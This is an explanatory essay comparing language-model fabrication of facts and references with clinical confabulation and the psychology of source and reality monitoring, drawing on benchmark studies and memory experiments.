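# Language model fabrication compared with human confabulation and source monitoring

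## What is being compared when a model's fabrication is called a confabulation?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which generate text by predicting how it is likely to continue. These models sometimes produce falsehoods in the same fluent, assured prose as the rest of their output. Most people call such a falsehood a hallucination, but some researchers prefer confabulation, a clinical term for the false memories that certain patients with brain damage report in good faith. Fabrication is the neutral term for any false content that a model produces without basis in its input or training data.

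The case for the word "confabulation" is partly about careful language, but one version of it makes a claim that experiments can test. Some confabulating patients appear to lose track of whether they lived through an event, heard about it or imagined it, and a language model might fabricate for a similar reason.

One fabrication can be described in many ways, as this example shows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, Carnegie Mellon, 2001.

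One could call ChatGPT's answer a false perception, as if the model saw a title that was not there. It also looks like a false memory, since the university is right, the year is off by one, and the title contains "online" and "machine learning", as a blurred recollection might. It could also be a guess at what a learning theorist of that period would have called a thesis. Kalai and colleagues take this view and compare the models to students bluffing in an exam. And it would be something like a lie if the model registered that it had no title and gave one anyway to make the user believe it. All four descriptions fit the same printed answer but differ on what happened before it appeared, so we cannot tell from the text alone which is correct.

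Newer models still invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of responses, the title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it supplied were fabricated. The test was harder than everyday use because 50 of the 69 removed references were themselves fabrications that had been published.

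### Hallucination and confabulation in the clinic

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no matching external stimulus, such as a voice that a person with schizophrenia hears in an empty room. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that applying the word to a chatbot implies that the chatbot perceives. ChatGPT had no dissertation in front of it to misread. Speech recognition comes closer to the clinical sense because the system receives a signal that it can get wrong. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, discuss Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system, which sometimes writes down words when nobody has spoken. They see no experience behind the error.

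StatPearls, an online medical reference, defines confabulation as a false memory that a patient produces without intending to deceive. The patient believes the memory, which is why confabulation is nicknamed "honest lying". It is reported most often in Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder that follows thiamine deficiency, usually in heavy drinkers, but it also occurs after head injuries and aneurysms and in Alzheimer's disease.

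*Stranger than Fiction* (2017) describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage, who correctly reports that he is married and has four children. He then says he has been married for four months, though he has been married for thirty years. Asked how he could have four children in four months, he answers, also falsely, that they are adopted. Henry seems to invent the adoption on the spot to reconcile four children with a four-month marriage, which makes it hard to see that answer as a faded memory.

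Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulation, a wrong answer to a question, from spontaneous confabulation, a false account that nobody asked for. StatPearls illustrates the provoked kind with a patient who is asked to name the forty-fourth US president and gives a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know". Spontaneous confabulation may occur during dinner conversation, and some patients act on what they have said. The fabrications of a chatbot that only replies to users resemble provoked confabulation much more obviously than they resemble spontaneous confabulation.

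According to *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020), researchers have not agreed on the definition, classification or causes of confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, include both statements and actions that unintentionally conflict with the person's history or situation, and they trace confabulation to lesions in more than 20 brain areas. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017) disputes that a confabulation has to be false, because a patient can fill a gap and happen to be right. If that is correct, confabulation is defined by how it is produced, and a model that guesses a thesis title correctly has done the same thing as one that guesses wrong.

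### The same words in AI research

AI researchers originally used "hallucination" for machine translations or summaries that were "unfaithful to the provided source content", an older definition quoted in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024). The paper's example is a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumps over a creek. A translation that changes the boy to a girl contradicts the source, and one that calls the creek "large" adds a detail that isn't in the source but might be true.

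Chatbots often answer questions with no document attached, so their answers are now checked against facts about the world instead of a source document. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article that accompanies the dissertation study, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The term is still used loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

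Confabulation is also used in more than one sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses it for what others call hallucination, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random part of a model's word choice. For example, a model asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They distinguish such errors from misconceptions that a model has learned from its training text and repeats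 consistently.

Kim and colleagues define confabulation in almost the opposite way, although the two papers share an author, Yarin Gal of Oxford. They count an error as a confabulation only if the model never gives the right answer or expresses doubt, however one rewords the question, changes the instructions or adjusts how the software samples words. They would call the sotorasib error a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes gets the answer right. An error can still meet both definitions. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three tries, which is arbitrary enough for Farquhar and colleagues' definition. The error also meets Kim and colleagues' definition if none of these changes produces the right date or an admission of doubt.

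Sincere belief is central to the clinical concept, but a researcher can apply either technical test without taking a view on whether a model believes things. So a result about "confabulation" in one of these technical senses does not by itself establish whether models resemble patients.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

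p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights over an enormous body of text to make the actual next token more probable. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can later produce from its weights alone, without drawing on the text in its input. The training objective scores only the prediction, so it doesn't directly reward keeping a record of which document supplied a fact.

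A model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, but its context changes. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including the developer's instructions, any documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier output. All of it enters the network as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the turns. As the model processes this sequence, it computes further arrays of numbers, called activations. These may hold information that does not appear in the answer, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from them. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that activations carry signals of factual accuracy and of the model's uncertainty.

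Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding responses that people or automatic graders prefer.

Pretraining and post-training both give reasons for fabrication that have nothing to do with tracking sources. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. They prove that a pretrained model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text should err on such facts at a rate roughly no lower than the share of them that occur exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the number of items seen once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.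 The problem in post-training is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess can never score worse than admitting ignorance.

The statistical part of this account explains invented references poorly. Publications tend to be listed in many places, such as home pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so few should appear only once, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such data less reliably than a plain database of titles. On that view, ChatGPT's near miss with the dissertation is mainly a storage problem.

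### The thesis under test

Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for the processes by which a person judges the origin of a memory or belief. The source-monitoring thesis is that fabrication is a failure to track where content came from. For a language model, this would mean that nothing effectively separates what it learned in training from what it is making up, so both come out in the same form.

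De Boer and colleagues come close to asserting this when they write that language models "lack robust source tracking", because models produce fluent text with no metadata and no check on origins. That is a fair description of the output, but it doesn't establish what the activations contain, and they say that models resemble patients in observable behaviour, not in mechanism. If a model has a usable signal that an answer is a guess and gives the answer anyway, the fault lies in how it uses the signal or in what training rewarded.

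Berberette and colleagues use the term source amnesia, which in people means remembering a fact but not where, when or how one learned it. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and it gave a short description. When they asked for a citation, it named and summarised a paper that does not exist. In the dissertation case the content was false, but here the false part is the source report, the statement about where an answer came from. Source amnesia describes only part of this, because a person who has merely forgotten where a fact came from can say "I read it somewhere", whereas LLaMA-2 gave a false source.

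### What "source" can mean for a model

For a model the word "source" runs together at least five questions, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

1. Which training document did the content come from? Often there is no single answer, because a fact may occur in thousands of documents or emerge from several, so a model can have the fact without having a document to name. An invented reference may have no document behind it at all. When Topaz and colleagues reused passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print, the models hardly ever reproduced the published fabrication. They made up new ones.

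2. Did it come from training or from the present context? The two can disagree. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) imagines a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world and wrong for the passage. A model might tell these two origins apart perfectly well and still have no idea which training document was involved.

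3. Who put the words into the context: the model itself, the user, or a tool such as a search engine? A model could register correctly that a claim stands in the context and credit it to the wrong party. Position is an imperfect guide, since a developer can write text into the model's own turn, a technique known as prefill, and the text then looks like the model's output.

4. Is it stored knowledge or a guess made on the spot? Both come out of the same weights, so knowing that an answer came "from training" does not settle this. A single line can mix the two. Among references that pointed to a real paper, Topaz and colleagues found the journal right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the rest.

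5. What actually caused the answer? A true and relevant source need not be the cause. Had LLaMA-2 cited a genuine paper on detritivores, the citation would have supported the description, and the claim that the description came from that paper could still have been false. A hint in the user's question can likewise settle an answer that the model then justifies from a textbook.

Search tools help with some of these problems but not others. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, places pages in the model's context and cites them, so readers can check the sources. But a link beside a sentence does not establish that the sentence came from that page. The model may have drawn the claim from its weights and attached the link afterwards, or added a detail that the page lacks.

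## How do people judge where a memory came from?

Someone who wonders whether they locked the door this morning or only thought about locking it may have nothing to consult except the memory itself. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye called the process of making such judgments "reality monitoring." It is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined or thought. Source monitoring also includes telling outside sources apart, such as remembering which of two friends told a story.

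Johnson came to the subject through research on how people understand sentences. *The Cognitive Neuropsychology of False Memories* (Dodson and Schacter, 2002) describes an experiment in which she and her colleagues had people listen to a sentence about a spy who threw a secret document into a fireplace just in time. Listeners later tended to claim they had heard that the spy burned the document, mistaking their own inference for part of the sentence. If people routinely add inferences like this to what they hear, it is surprising that memory is as reliable as it is. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, Johnson recalls the question that bothered her: "What keeps us from careening into a dysfunctional land of fabrication?"

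### Inferring a source from features

In 1981, Johnson and Raye proposed an account of how people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they imagined. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, extended it to sources of every kind and applied it to eyewitness testimony, plagiarism and fiction that people take for fact. They start from the premise that people infer a memory's source from its features, because memories carry no labels stating where they came from.

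Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, list the kinds of features people use to judge where a memory came from. These are sensory details such as colour or pitch, the place and time of the event, its meaning, the emotions that went with it, and traces of "cognitive operations", the mental work of reasoning, searching for a word or building up an image. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures might conclude that it came from the radio.

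Judging where a memory came from can go wrong at several stages. During an event, the brain has to link the event's features into one memory, which Dodson and Schacter call feature binding. A distracted person may keep only fragments, such as a fact without the journal it appeared in. Later, a cue reactivates some of the features, and activation spreads from those to the rest. A vague cue, such as "having breakfast with a friend", can bring back the wrong episode because it matches many. The person then has to decide whether they are remembering something that happened or something they once imagined.

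People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and with little effort. On average, memories of perceived events contain more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of things people generated themselves contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. People weigh these features or compare the memory with others whose source they know. These features can mislead, because a memory of a vivid daydream can have more sensory detail than a memory of a dull meeting. The judgment also depends on how much detail a person requires before accepting a memory as real.

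Sometimes people check more slowly and deliberately, using other knowledge. They may doubt a memory because someone else who was there remembers the event differently, or trust it more because they find a train ticket in a pocket. *Memory of Fictional Information* gives the example of a reader who works out that a piece of information came from fiction by remembering the armchair where they read the novel.

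People can also name a source correctly by guessing, without remembering it. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, someone who has forgotten where a claim appeared may credit it to a left-wing newspaper because the claim matches the newspaper's politics. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* explains that when people recognise an item but cannot recall its source, their guesses tend to match how often that type of item came from each source. Experiments therefore have to allow for correct guesses.

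### Telling imagined words from perceived ones

Garrison and colleagues tested reality monitoring in 45 healthy adults with familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants received the whole pair on some trials, and on others received only "Laurel and …" and had to supply the second word. They saw the pairs on a screen or heard them through headphones, and said the completed pair aloud or silently. After each block of 24 pairs, the experimenters presented the first words again, mixed with 12 new ones, and asked whether the participant had perceived the partner word, had imagined it, or had not encountered the pair.

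Participants recognised pairs better if they had completed them themselves, scoring 89.8% on these and 82.8% on pairs they had received whole, after a correction for false alarms. They were worse at identifying imagined words as imagined when they had heard the pairs than when they had seen them on a screen, probably because a word said in one's head resembles a spoken word more than a printed one. Their accuracy for perceived words hardly changed. In the headphone blocks, participants recognised the imagined words at least as well as the perceived ones, so their difficulty came from poor evidence about the source rather than weak memory.

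They also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse, a pattern known as externalisation bias. One explanation is that people expect to remember what they produced themselves, a belief that gave *If I had said it I would have remembered it* its title. If they don't remember coming up with a word, they conclude that it came from outside. The same reasoning would also explain why people who wrongly recognise a new word tend to credit it to someone else.

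People confuse imagined and perceived events more often when their memories of the two are more alike. People who imagine words in a particular speaker's voice are more likely to claim later that they heard the speaker say them than people who imagine the words in their own voice. In Henkel and Franklin's experiments, reported in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, participants more often claimed to have seen an imagined object if it resembled something they had seen. The errors increased with the number of similar objects they had seen, which suggests that people can use details from one memory as evidence for another.

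Mental effort helps people distinguish what they imagined from what they perceived. When people look at half of a shape and imagine the rest, they find it easier if the shape is symmetrical about a vertical axis than about a horizontal one. They later have trouble remembering whether they saw half or all of the easy shapes, but not the harder ones, presumably because the effort of completing the harder shapes leaves a usable trace. *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories* (Raye and Johnson, 1980) found that speakers in a conversation were better than listeners at identifying who had said a word. Effort may also explain this result, since speakers had to separate their own words from another person's, while listeners had to tell two other people's words apart.

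Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977), in *Fact and fantasy*, varied how often people saw an item and how often they had to recall it. Recalling an item more often led people to overestimate how often they had seen it.

### Scoring source judgements

Accuracy alone is a poor measure in these experiments, because a person who answers "I heard it" every time gets every heard word right. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to tell two sources apart from a bias towards one answer. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, apply the same measures to language models in a word-pair task, described in a later section.

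Two proportions go into the calculation:

- **H**, the hit rate, is the proportion of self-generated items to which a person answers "I generated this".
- **F**, the false-alarm rate, is the proportion of items from outside to which the person gives the same answer.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of 0.5 gives zero, larger proportions give positive numbers and smaller ones give negative numbers. The two measures are:

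d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The first, d' ("d prime"), measures discrimination. It is zero when a person says "I generated this" equally often for both kinds of item, and negative when they say it more often for items they didn't generate. The second, c, measures bias. With H and F defined as above, a positive c means the person is reluctant to claim items as their own, and a negative c means they claim items too readily.

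Take an invented example. Maria thinks up 100 words and hears another 100. Later she says "I generated this" for 80 of her own words and 10 of the words she heard, so H is 0.80 and F is 0.10. The corresponding z values are 0.84 and −1.28:

d' = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

c = −(0.84 − 1.28) / 2 = 0.22

Maria is good at telling the sources apart. Her positive c reflects an externalisation bias, because she credits 20 of her own words to someone else but claims only 10 of the words she heard as her own. Suppose Tom takes the same test and says "I generated this" for 90 of his own words and 20 of those he heard. Like Maria, he has a d' of 2.12 and gets 170 of the 200 judgements right. But his c is −0.22, so he tends to take credit for other people's words.

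If someone gets every self-generated word right, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. Ranjan and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a response to the count and one to the number of trials. A person with 20 hits out of 20 then has an H of 20.5/21, or about 0.98. Scores near the ceiling therefore depend partly on the number of trials.

These formulas are for tests with two possible answers, and they assume that the person did encounter the item. When a test adds a third answer, "new", the analysis must also account for whether the person recognised the item. Garrison and colleagues calculated source accuracy only over the items that participants recognised. Other researchers fit statistical models that estimate recognition, source discrimination and guessing separately.

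### Words that nobody presented

The best-known laboratory method for producing false memories uses lists of related words. A person studies truck, bus, train, jeep, garage, highway and other words connected with "car", but "car" itself is not on the list. Researchers call this method the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure, after James Deese, who devised it in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived it in 1995. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, people recalled the missing word for about 40% of the lists. On recognition tests, people often accept the missing word as readily as the words they studied.

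False recognition increases with the number of related words studied. Dodson and Schacter report an experiment in which each list contained either 4 or 16 related words, with filler words to keep the lists equally long. People recognised the studied words at about the same rate, 58% and 61%, but they falsely recognised related new words 41% of the time after studying 4 related words and 67% after studying 16.

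Source misattribution is one possible explanation. While studying the list, a person may think of "car", which isn't on it, and later mistake that thought for a word they saw or heard. That would be a failure of reality monitoring in the strict sense. The word could also seem familiar just because it resembles so many studied words, or the person may remember the gist of the list but lose the details that distinguish one word from another.

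Koutstaal and Schacter found evidence that people can falsely recognise an item without having generated it themselves. Participants who studied many pictures from categories such as shoes and cars later falsely recognised new pictures from the same categories. Someone studying pictures of shoes could easily think of the word "shoe", but is unlikely to have imagined the exact new photograph in the test. Source confusion could still contribute to false recognition with the word lists, and Dodson and Schacter note that the explanations can apply together. But false recognition alone does not show that someone confused a thought with a perception.

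Miller and Wolford (1999) argue that people may simply have a response bias, setting a lower standard for accepting words that fit a list's theme. Heit, Brockdorff and Lamberts, in *Strategic processes in false recognition memory*, controlled when participants had to respond and found that false recognition was highest when they answered early and declined when they had more time, which is consistent with slower checking catching some errors. Warning people about the effect mainly made them more cautious about every word. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) raise the objection that a list built around one missing word is unlike most of what people have to remember, so the high error rates may not carry over to everyday memory.

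### Memories from other people's suggestions

In the misinformation effect, people report details they learned after an event as part of the event itself. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed students slides of a car approaching a road sign, then asked a question that mentioned either the right sign or a wrong one. For example, some students saw a stop sign and then answered a question that mentioned a yield sign. When students later had to choose between slides showing the two signs, 75% of those given accurate information chose correctly, compared with 41% of those given misleading information.

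This could mean that the suggestion damages the original memory, but a person could also remember the suggested detail and be wrong only about where it came from. Stephen Lindsay and Johnson tested this second possibility in 1989. They showed people a picture of an office and then gave some of them a written description that mentioned objects missing from the picture. On a yes/no test of what had been in the picture, people who had read the misleading description often accepted the suggested objects. The misinformation effect disappeared among those who instead took a source test, which asked whether each object had appeared in the picture, in the text, in both or in neither.

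So the people in the first group probably had information about the source that they were not using. They answered "yes" if an object seemed familiar, whereas the source question made people look for more specific evidence. Asking about sources does not always prevent errors, though. Zaragoza and Lane (1994) found that misled people could still claim to have seen suggested items when asked directly about sources. Such questions cannot help if the evidence is missing or misleading.

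Suggested memories can be very detailed. In *Qualities of the unreal*, Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986) cite a witness who described a nonexistent tape recorder as small and black, in a case, with no visible antenna. In their own comparison, descriptions of suggested objects contained fewer sensory details than descriptions of real ones, and more hedging and references to thought processes. Johnson and Raye would predict this difference, but it is a difference between averages and does not reliably identify any single description as false.

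### Unconscious plagiarism and source amnesia

In most of the misattributions described so far, people attribute something from their own mind to the outside world. They make the opposite error in unconscious plagiarism, also called cryptomnesia, when they remember another person's idea and take it for their own. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017), an interview with the neuroscientist Jon Simons, links cryptomnesia to everyday errors of reality monitoring.

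Brown and Murphy (1989) produced inadvertent plagiarism in the laboratory by having small groups take turns naming members of categories, such as sports or musical instruments. Participants then tried to recall their own contributions and to think of new ones. They plagiarised in every part of the task, in roughly 3% to 9% of responses. Participants who listed someone else's word as their own remembered the word but got its origin wrong, while those who offered an old word as new may not have realised that they were remembering anything.

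Everyone has a mild form of source amnesia, since few people can recall learning that Paris is the capital of France. *Who Said What?* describes this as the difference between remembering an event and merely knowing something. Forgetting the source becomes a problem when the fact is recent or its reliability depends on who said it. Older people and some patients with frontal lobe damage are more prone to source amnesia.

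Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire (1989) taught patients with frontal damage obscure facts and tested them about a week later. The patients recalled the facts about as well as healthy people of the same age but made more mistakes about when and where they had learned them. If an experiment forces people to choose a source, someone who has forgotten the source can appear to hold a false belief about it.

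### Remembering, attributing and being confident

Remembering an item, attributing it to a source and being confident in that attribution are different things. The frontal patients could remember items but had trouble attributing them to a source. The reverse can also happen, as when someone remembers that their doctor warned them but not what the warning was. Laboratory tests seldom detect this because they usually score source judgements only for items that the person recognises.

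Recognizing an item generally requires less information than identifying its source. A sense of familiarity may be enough to know that a word is old, but attributing it to one of two speakers requires information specific to one of them. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, describe source attribution as relying on more complete information than item recognition does. Consistent with this, when people have to respond after very short intervals, their accuracy at telling old items from new ones rises above chance earlier than their accuracy at telling perceived items from imagined ones.

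People can remember a fact correctly but be confidently wrong about how they learned it. Dodson and Schacter describe a study in which researchers asked people how they had heard the verdict in the O. J. Simpson murder trial, first three days after the announcement and again after 15 or 32 months. At 32 months, nearly 43% gave accounts with major distortions, and many participants were confident in their mistaken accounts. One man first reported hearing the news in a college lounge, but later remembered being at home with his father and sister.

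Ranjan and colleagues cite an earlier human version of the word-pair task in which people were as confident when they misjudged the source of imagined words as when they judged it correctly. Confidence can also be too low, as when someone correctly attributes a remark to a friend but insists they are only guessing.

The type 2 AUC separately measures how well confidence tracks accuracy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgement received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct judgement received a higher rating than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which judgements are correct. Someone with a high d' can still score 0.5 if their source judgements are mostly right but their confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

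## Is human confabulation a failure of source monitoring?

Some patients with brain damage leave the hospital to attend a meeting that nobody has called. Healthy people don't do this, but they often misjudge where a memory came from. Johnson and her colleagues proposed that the patients make the same kinds of source error, only far more seriously, for example by mistaking something they imagined for something that happened. Other researchers think that the patients search and check their memories badly, cannot tell which memories apply to the present, or have a disturbed sense of their own past and future.

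### Patients who act on false memories

*Spontaneous Confabulation and the Adaptation of Thought to Ongoing Reality* (Schnider, 2003) describes a 58-year-old woman in hospital after an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, burst near the front of her brain. She believed she was at home and had a baby to feed, but the child she meant was more than thirty years old. Another patient, a tax accountant with a severe head injury, left the hospital because he believed a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting with the county's financial director.

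Both beliefs had some basis in the patients' lives. The woman had once had a baby to feed, and an accountant goes to meetings. According to Schnider, the elements of such stories nearly always come from real events. Contrary evidence may surprise the patients without changing their minds. One man in a hospital in Berne thought he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

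In 1987 the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished provoked from spontaneous confabulation, and most researchers still start from that distinction. Provoked confabulation includes false answers to questions and "intrusions", the wrong words that people add when they recall a list. Healthy people confabulate in this way too, for instance when someone presses them for details of a holiday they remember poorly. The accountant's confabulation was spontaneous, and confusion as deep as his occurs only after brain damage.

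Spontaneous and provoked confabulation don't reliably occur together, although many later authors treated the spontaneous kind as a more severe form of the provoked kind. In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues studied 29 patients with amnesia. Ten acted on their false beliefs and were disoriented, making mistakes about such things as the date, where they were and why they were there. Several kept trying to leave for work, and one prepared for dinner guests who were not coming. One of these ten gave only one false answer on a long questionnaire about his life and general knowledge. A patient outside this group added 20 wrong words when recalling a word list but never acted on a false memory. An explanation of word-list errors may therefore not apply to patients who act on false beliefs.

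Spontaneous confabulation usually follows damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes, and especially to its rear inner portion. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, says that every reported patient with a well-defined lesion had damage either there or in an area directly connected to it. Dalla Barba and La Corte disagree and say that it can also follow damage elsewhere. They are partly describing different patients, because Schnider counts only people who act on their confabulations and are disoriented, and he excludes those with dementia. Orbitofrontal damage alone is not enough to cause the disorder. Nahum and colleagues list four patients with damage in this region who did not confabulate spontaneously.

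### Are patients covering up gaps?

An early theory was that patients invent memories to avoid the embarrassment of having none. If so, they should make up an answer whenever they can't remember one. Schnider and his colleagues tested this with questions about things that do not exist, such as "Where is Premola?" and "Who is Princess Lolita?" Anyone who answered had to be making something up. Confabulating patients were no more likely to answer than other patients with amnesia.

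Nahum and colleagues later gave 25 patients 15 questions of this kind, and 20 of the patients invented nothing. The researchers also used a questionnaire by Gianfranco Dalla Barba that includes questions a healthy person would answer with "I don't know". Patients confabulated so rarely on these questions that the researchers did not analyse them separately. So a patient may insist that he has a plane to catch and still admit that he doesn't know something else.

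*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (2023) describes one exception, C, a patient who confabulated on "don't know" questions about his own past. Nahum and colleagues also found that patients who invented more answers about nonexistent things gave more false answers on Dalla Barba's questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. That result depends heavily on one man, who told stories of spy missions and of soldiers landing in his garden by helicopter. Without him, the correlation recalculated from the published table falls to about 0.30 among the other 14 patients.

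Some confabulators do not have the kind of gap the theory requires. They fail at delayed recall but perform normally on a simple picture-recognition test. The review *Confabulations (II)* calls the early gap-filling models outdated. One can still say that a confabulation fills a gap, as *Stranger than Fiction* does when it describes Henry answering with hypotheses that are plausible given what he knows. That describes the answer's function without implying that Henry wanted to hide anything.

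### The source-monitoring account

According to Johnson, a confabulating patient mistakes where a memory, image or thought came from. The brain may have failed to store the details that identify its source, or the patient may accept the memory without checking those details properly. Some observations fit this account well. Schnider reports that confabulating patients may recall events they have only talked about as if they had lived through them, and several studies have found poor source memory in patients who confabulate spontaneously.

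But poor source memory is also common in people who do not confabulate, such as the frontal patients who learned obscure facts and forgot where they had learned them. In 1997, Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor tested how well G.S., a patient who confabulated, could remember which speaker had said what. He did badly, but so did matched patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. The researchers concluded that confabulation came from a combination of deficits, and Nahum and colleagues count the result against the source-memory account.

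The result counts against the simplest version of the account. If poor source memory were enough to cause confabulation, the other frontal patients should have confabulated too. Poor source memory could still be necessary, though, and a comparison with only one confabulator could easily miss a moderate difference. Remembering who spoke also doesn't test reality monitoring. G.S. could have been no worse than the others at identifying speakers but much worse at separating imagination from experience.

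Schnider has a different objection. He finds it hard to see how mistaking imagined events for real ones could explain why patients are so sure about their present situation. The woman with the "baby" really had once fed a baby, but she mistook that past duty for a current one. Johnson's definition of source includes the time and place of an event, so one could also call this a source error, but a theory that uses the same term for both errors still has to explain why she got up to feed the child.

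### Searching memory and checking what comes back

Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues explain confabulation as a failure of strategic retrieval. Some cues bring back a memory without effort, as when a familiar face brings back a name. A question such as "What did you do last weekend?" usually takes more effort. A person has to narrow down what to look for, search for it, and check whether the memory that comes back answers the question. A patient confabulates when the search activates the wrong memory and the check fails to reject it.

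People often accept or reject a memory almost at once, before examining its details. Gilboa and Moscovitch call the quick sense that a memory is the right one a "feeling of rightness". In confabulation, this feeling accompanies false memories. The trial *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017) describes it as strong enough to make patients resist the truth and act on what they believe. The feeling could explain why confabulators rarely seem to be guessing, since they have no reason to check a memory that feels right.

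The strategic retrieval and source monitoring accounts of confabulation make different predictions about memory for facts. In 1997, Moscovitch and Melo gave patients cue words and asked them to recall both personal experiences and historical events. Confabulating patients gave more false details about both than other patients did. Gilboa and colleagues (2006) asked patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories and again found more errors among the confabulators. A patient who gets a fairy tale wrong need not have mistaken an imagined event for a real one, because the story was never part of the patient's own experience.

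Kan, LaRocque and colleagues (2010) tested the checking stage more directly in *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation*. Their experiment is especially relevant to the comparison because most fabrications by language models concern facts, not a personal past. They had people judge statements such as one about Moses bringing two animals of each kind onto the Ark. Healthy people often accept this statement, although they know that it was Noah, because Moses and Noah have so much in common. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion.

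The researchers varied how closely the wrong word in a false statement resembled the right one. All groups accepted more false statements when the two words were similar. Patients with brain damage had more trouble with related words than healthy people did, whether or not they confabulated. Only the confabulators also accepted unusually many statements whose wrong word was unrelated to the right one, comparable to "Cleopatra built the Ark".

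The statement supplied the answer, so participants had little searching to do. The confabulators' errors therefore suggest a weakness in checking rather than a problem with sources, since the task never required anyone to remember where they had heard about the Ark. But the experiment measured whether patients would accept a false statement, and those who did might not have come up with it themselves.

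Evidence also suggests that frontal damage affects how people search their memory. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, describe a study in which researchers sampled sixteen events from patients' lives as they happened and later asked about them. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people and did not spontaneously use strategies to put them in order, but they described the events they retrieved in as much detail as healthy people. Patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, recalled fewer events and much less detail. The prefrontal patients therefore seem to have had more trouble reaching memories than storing them, although the study did not select them for confabulating.

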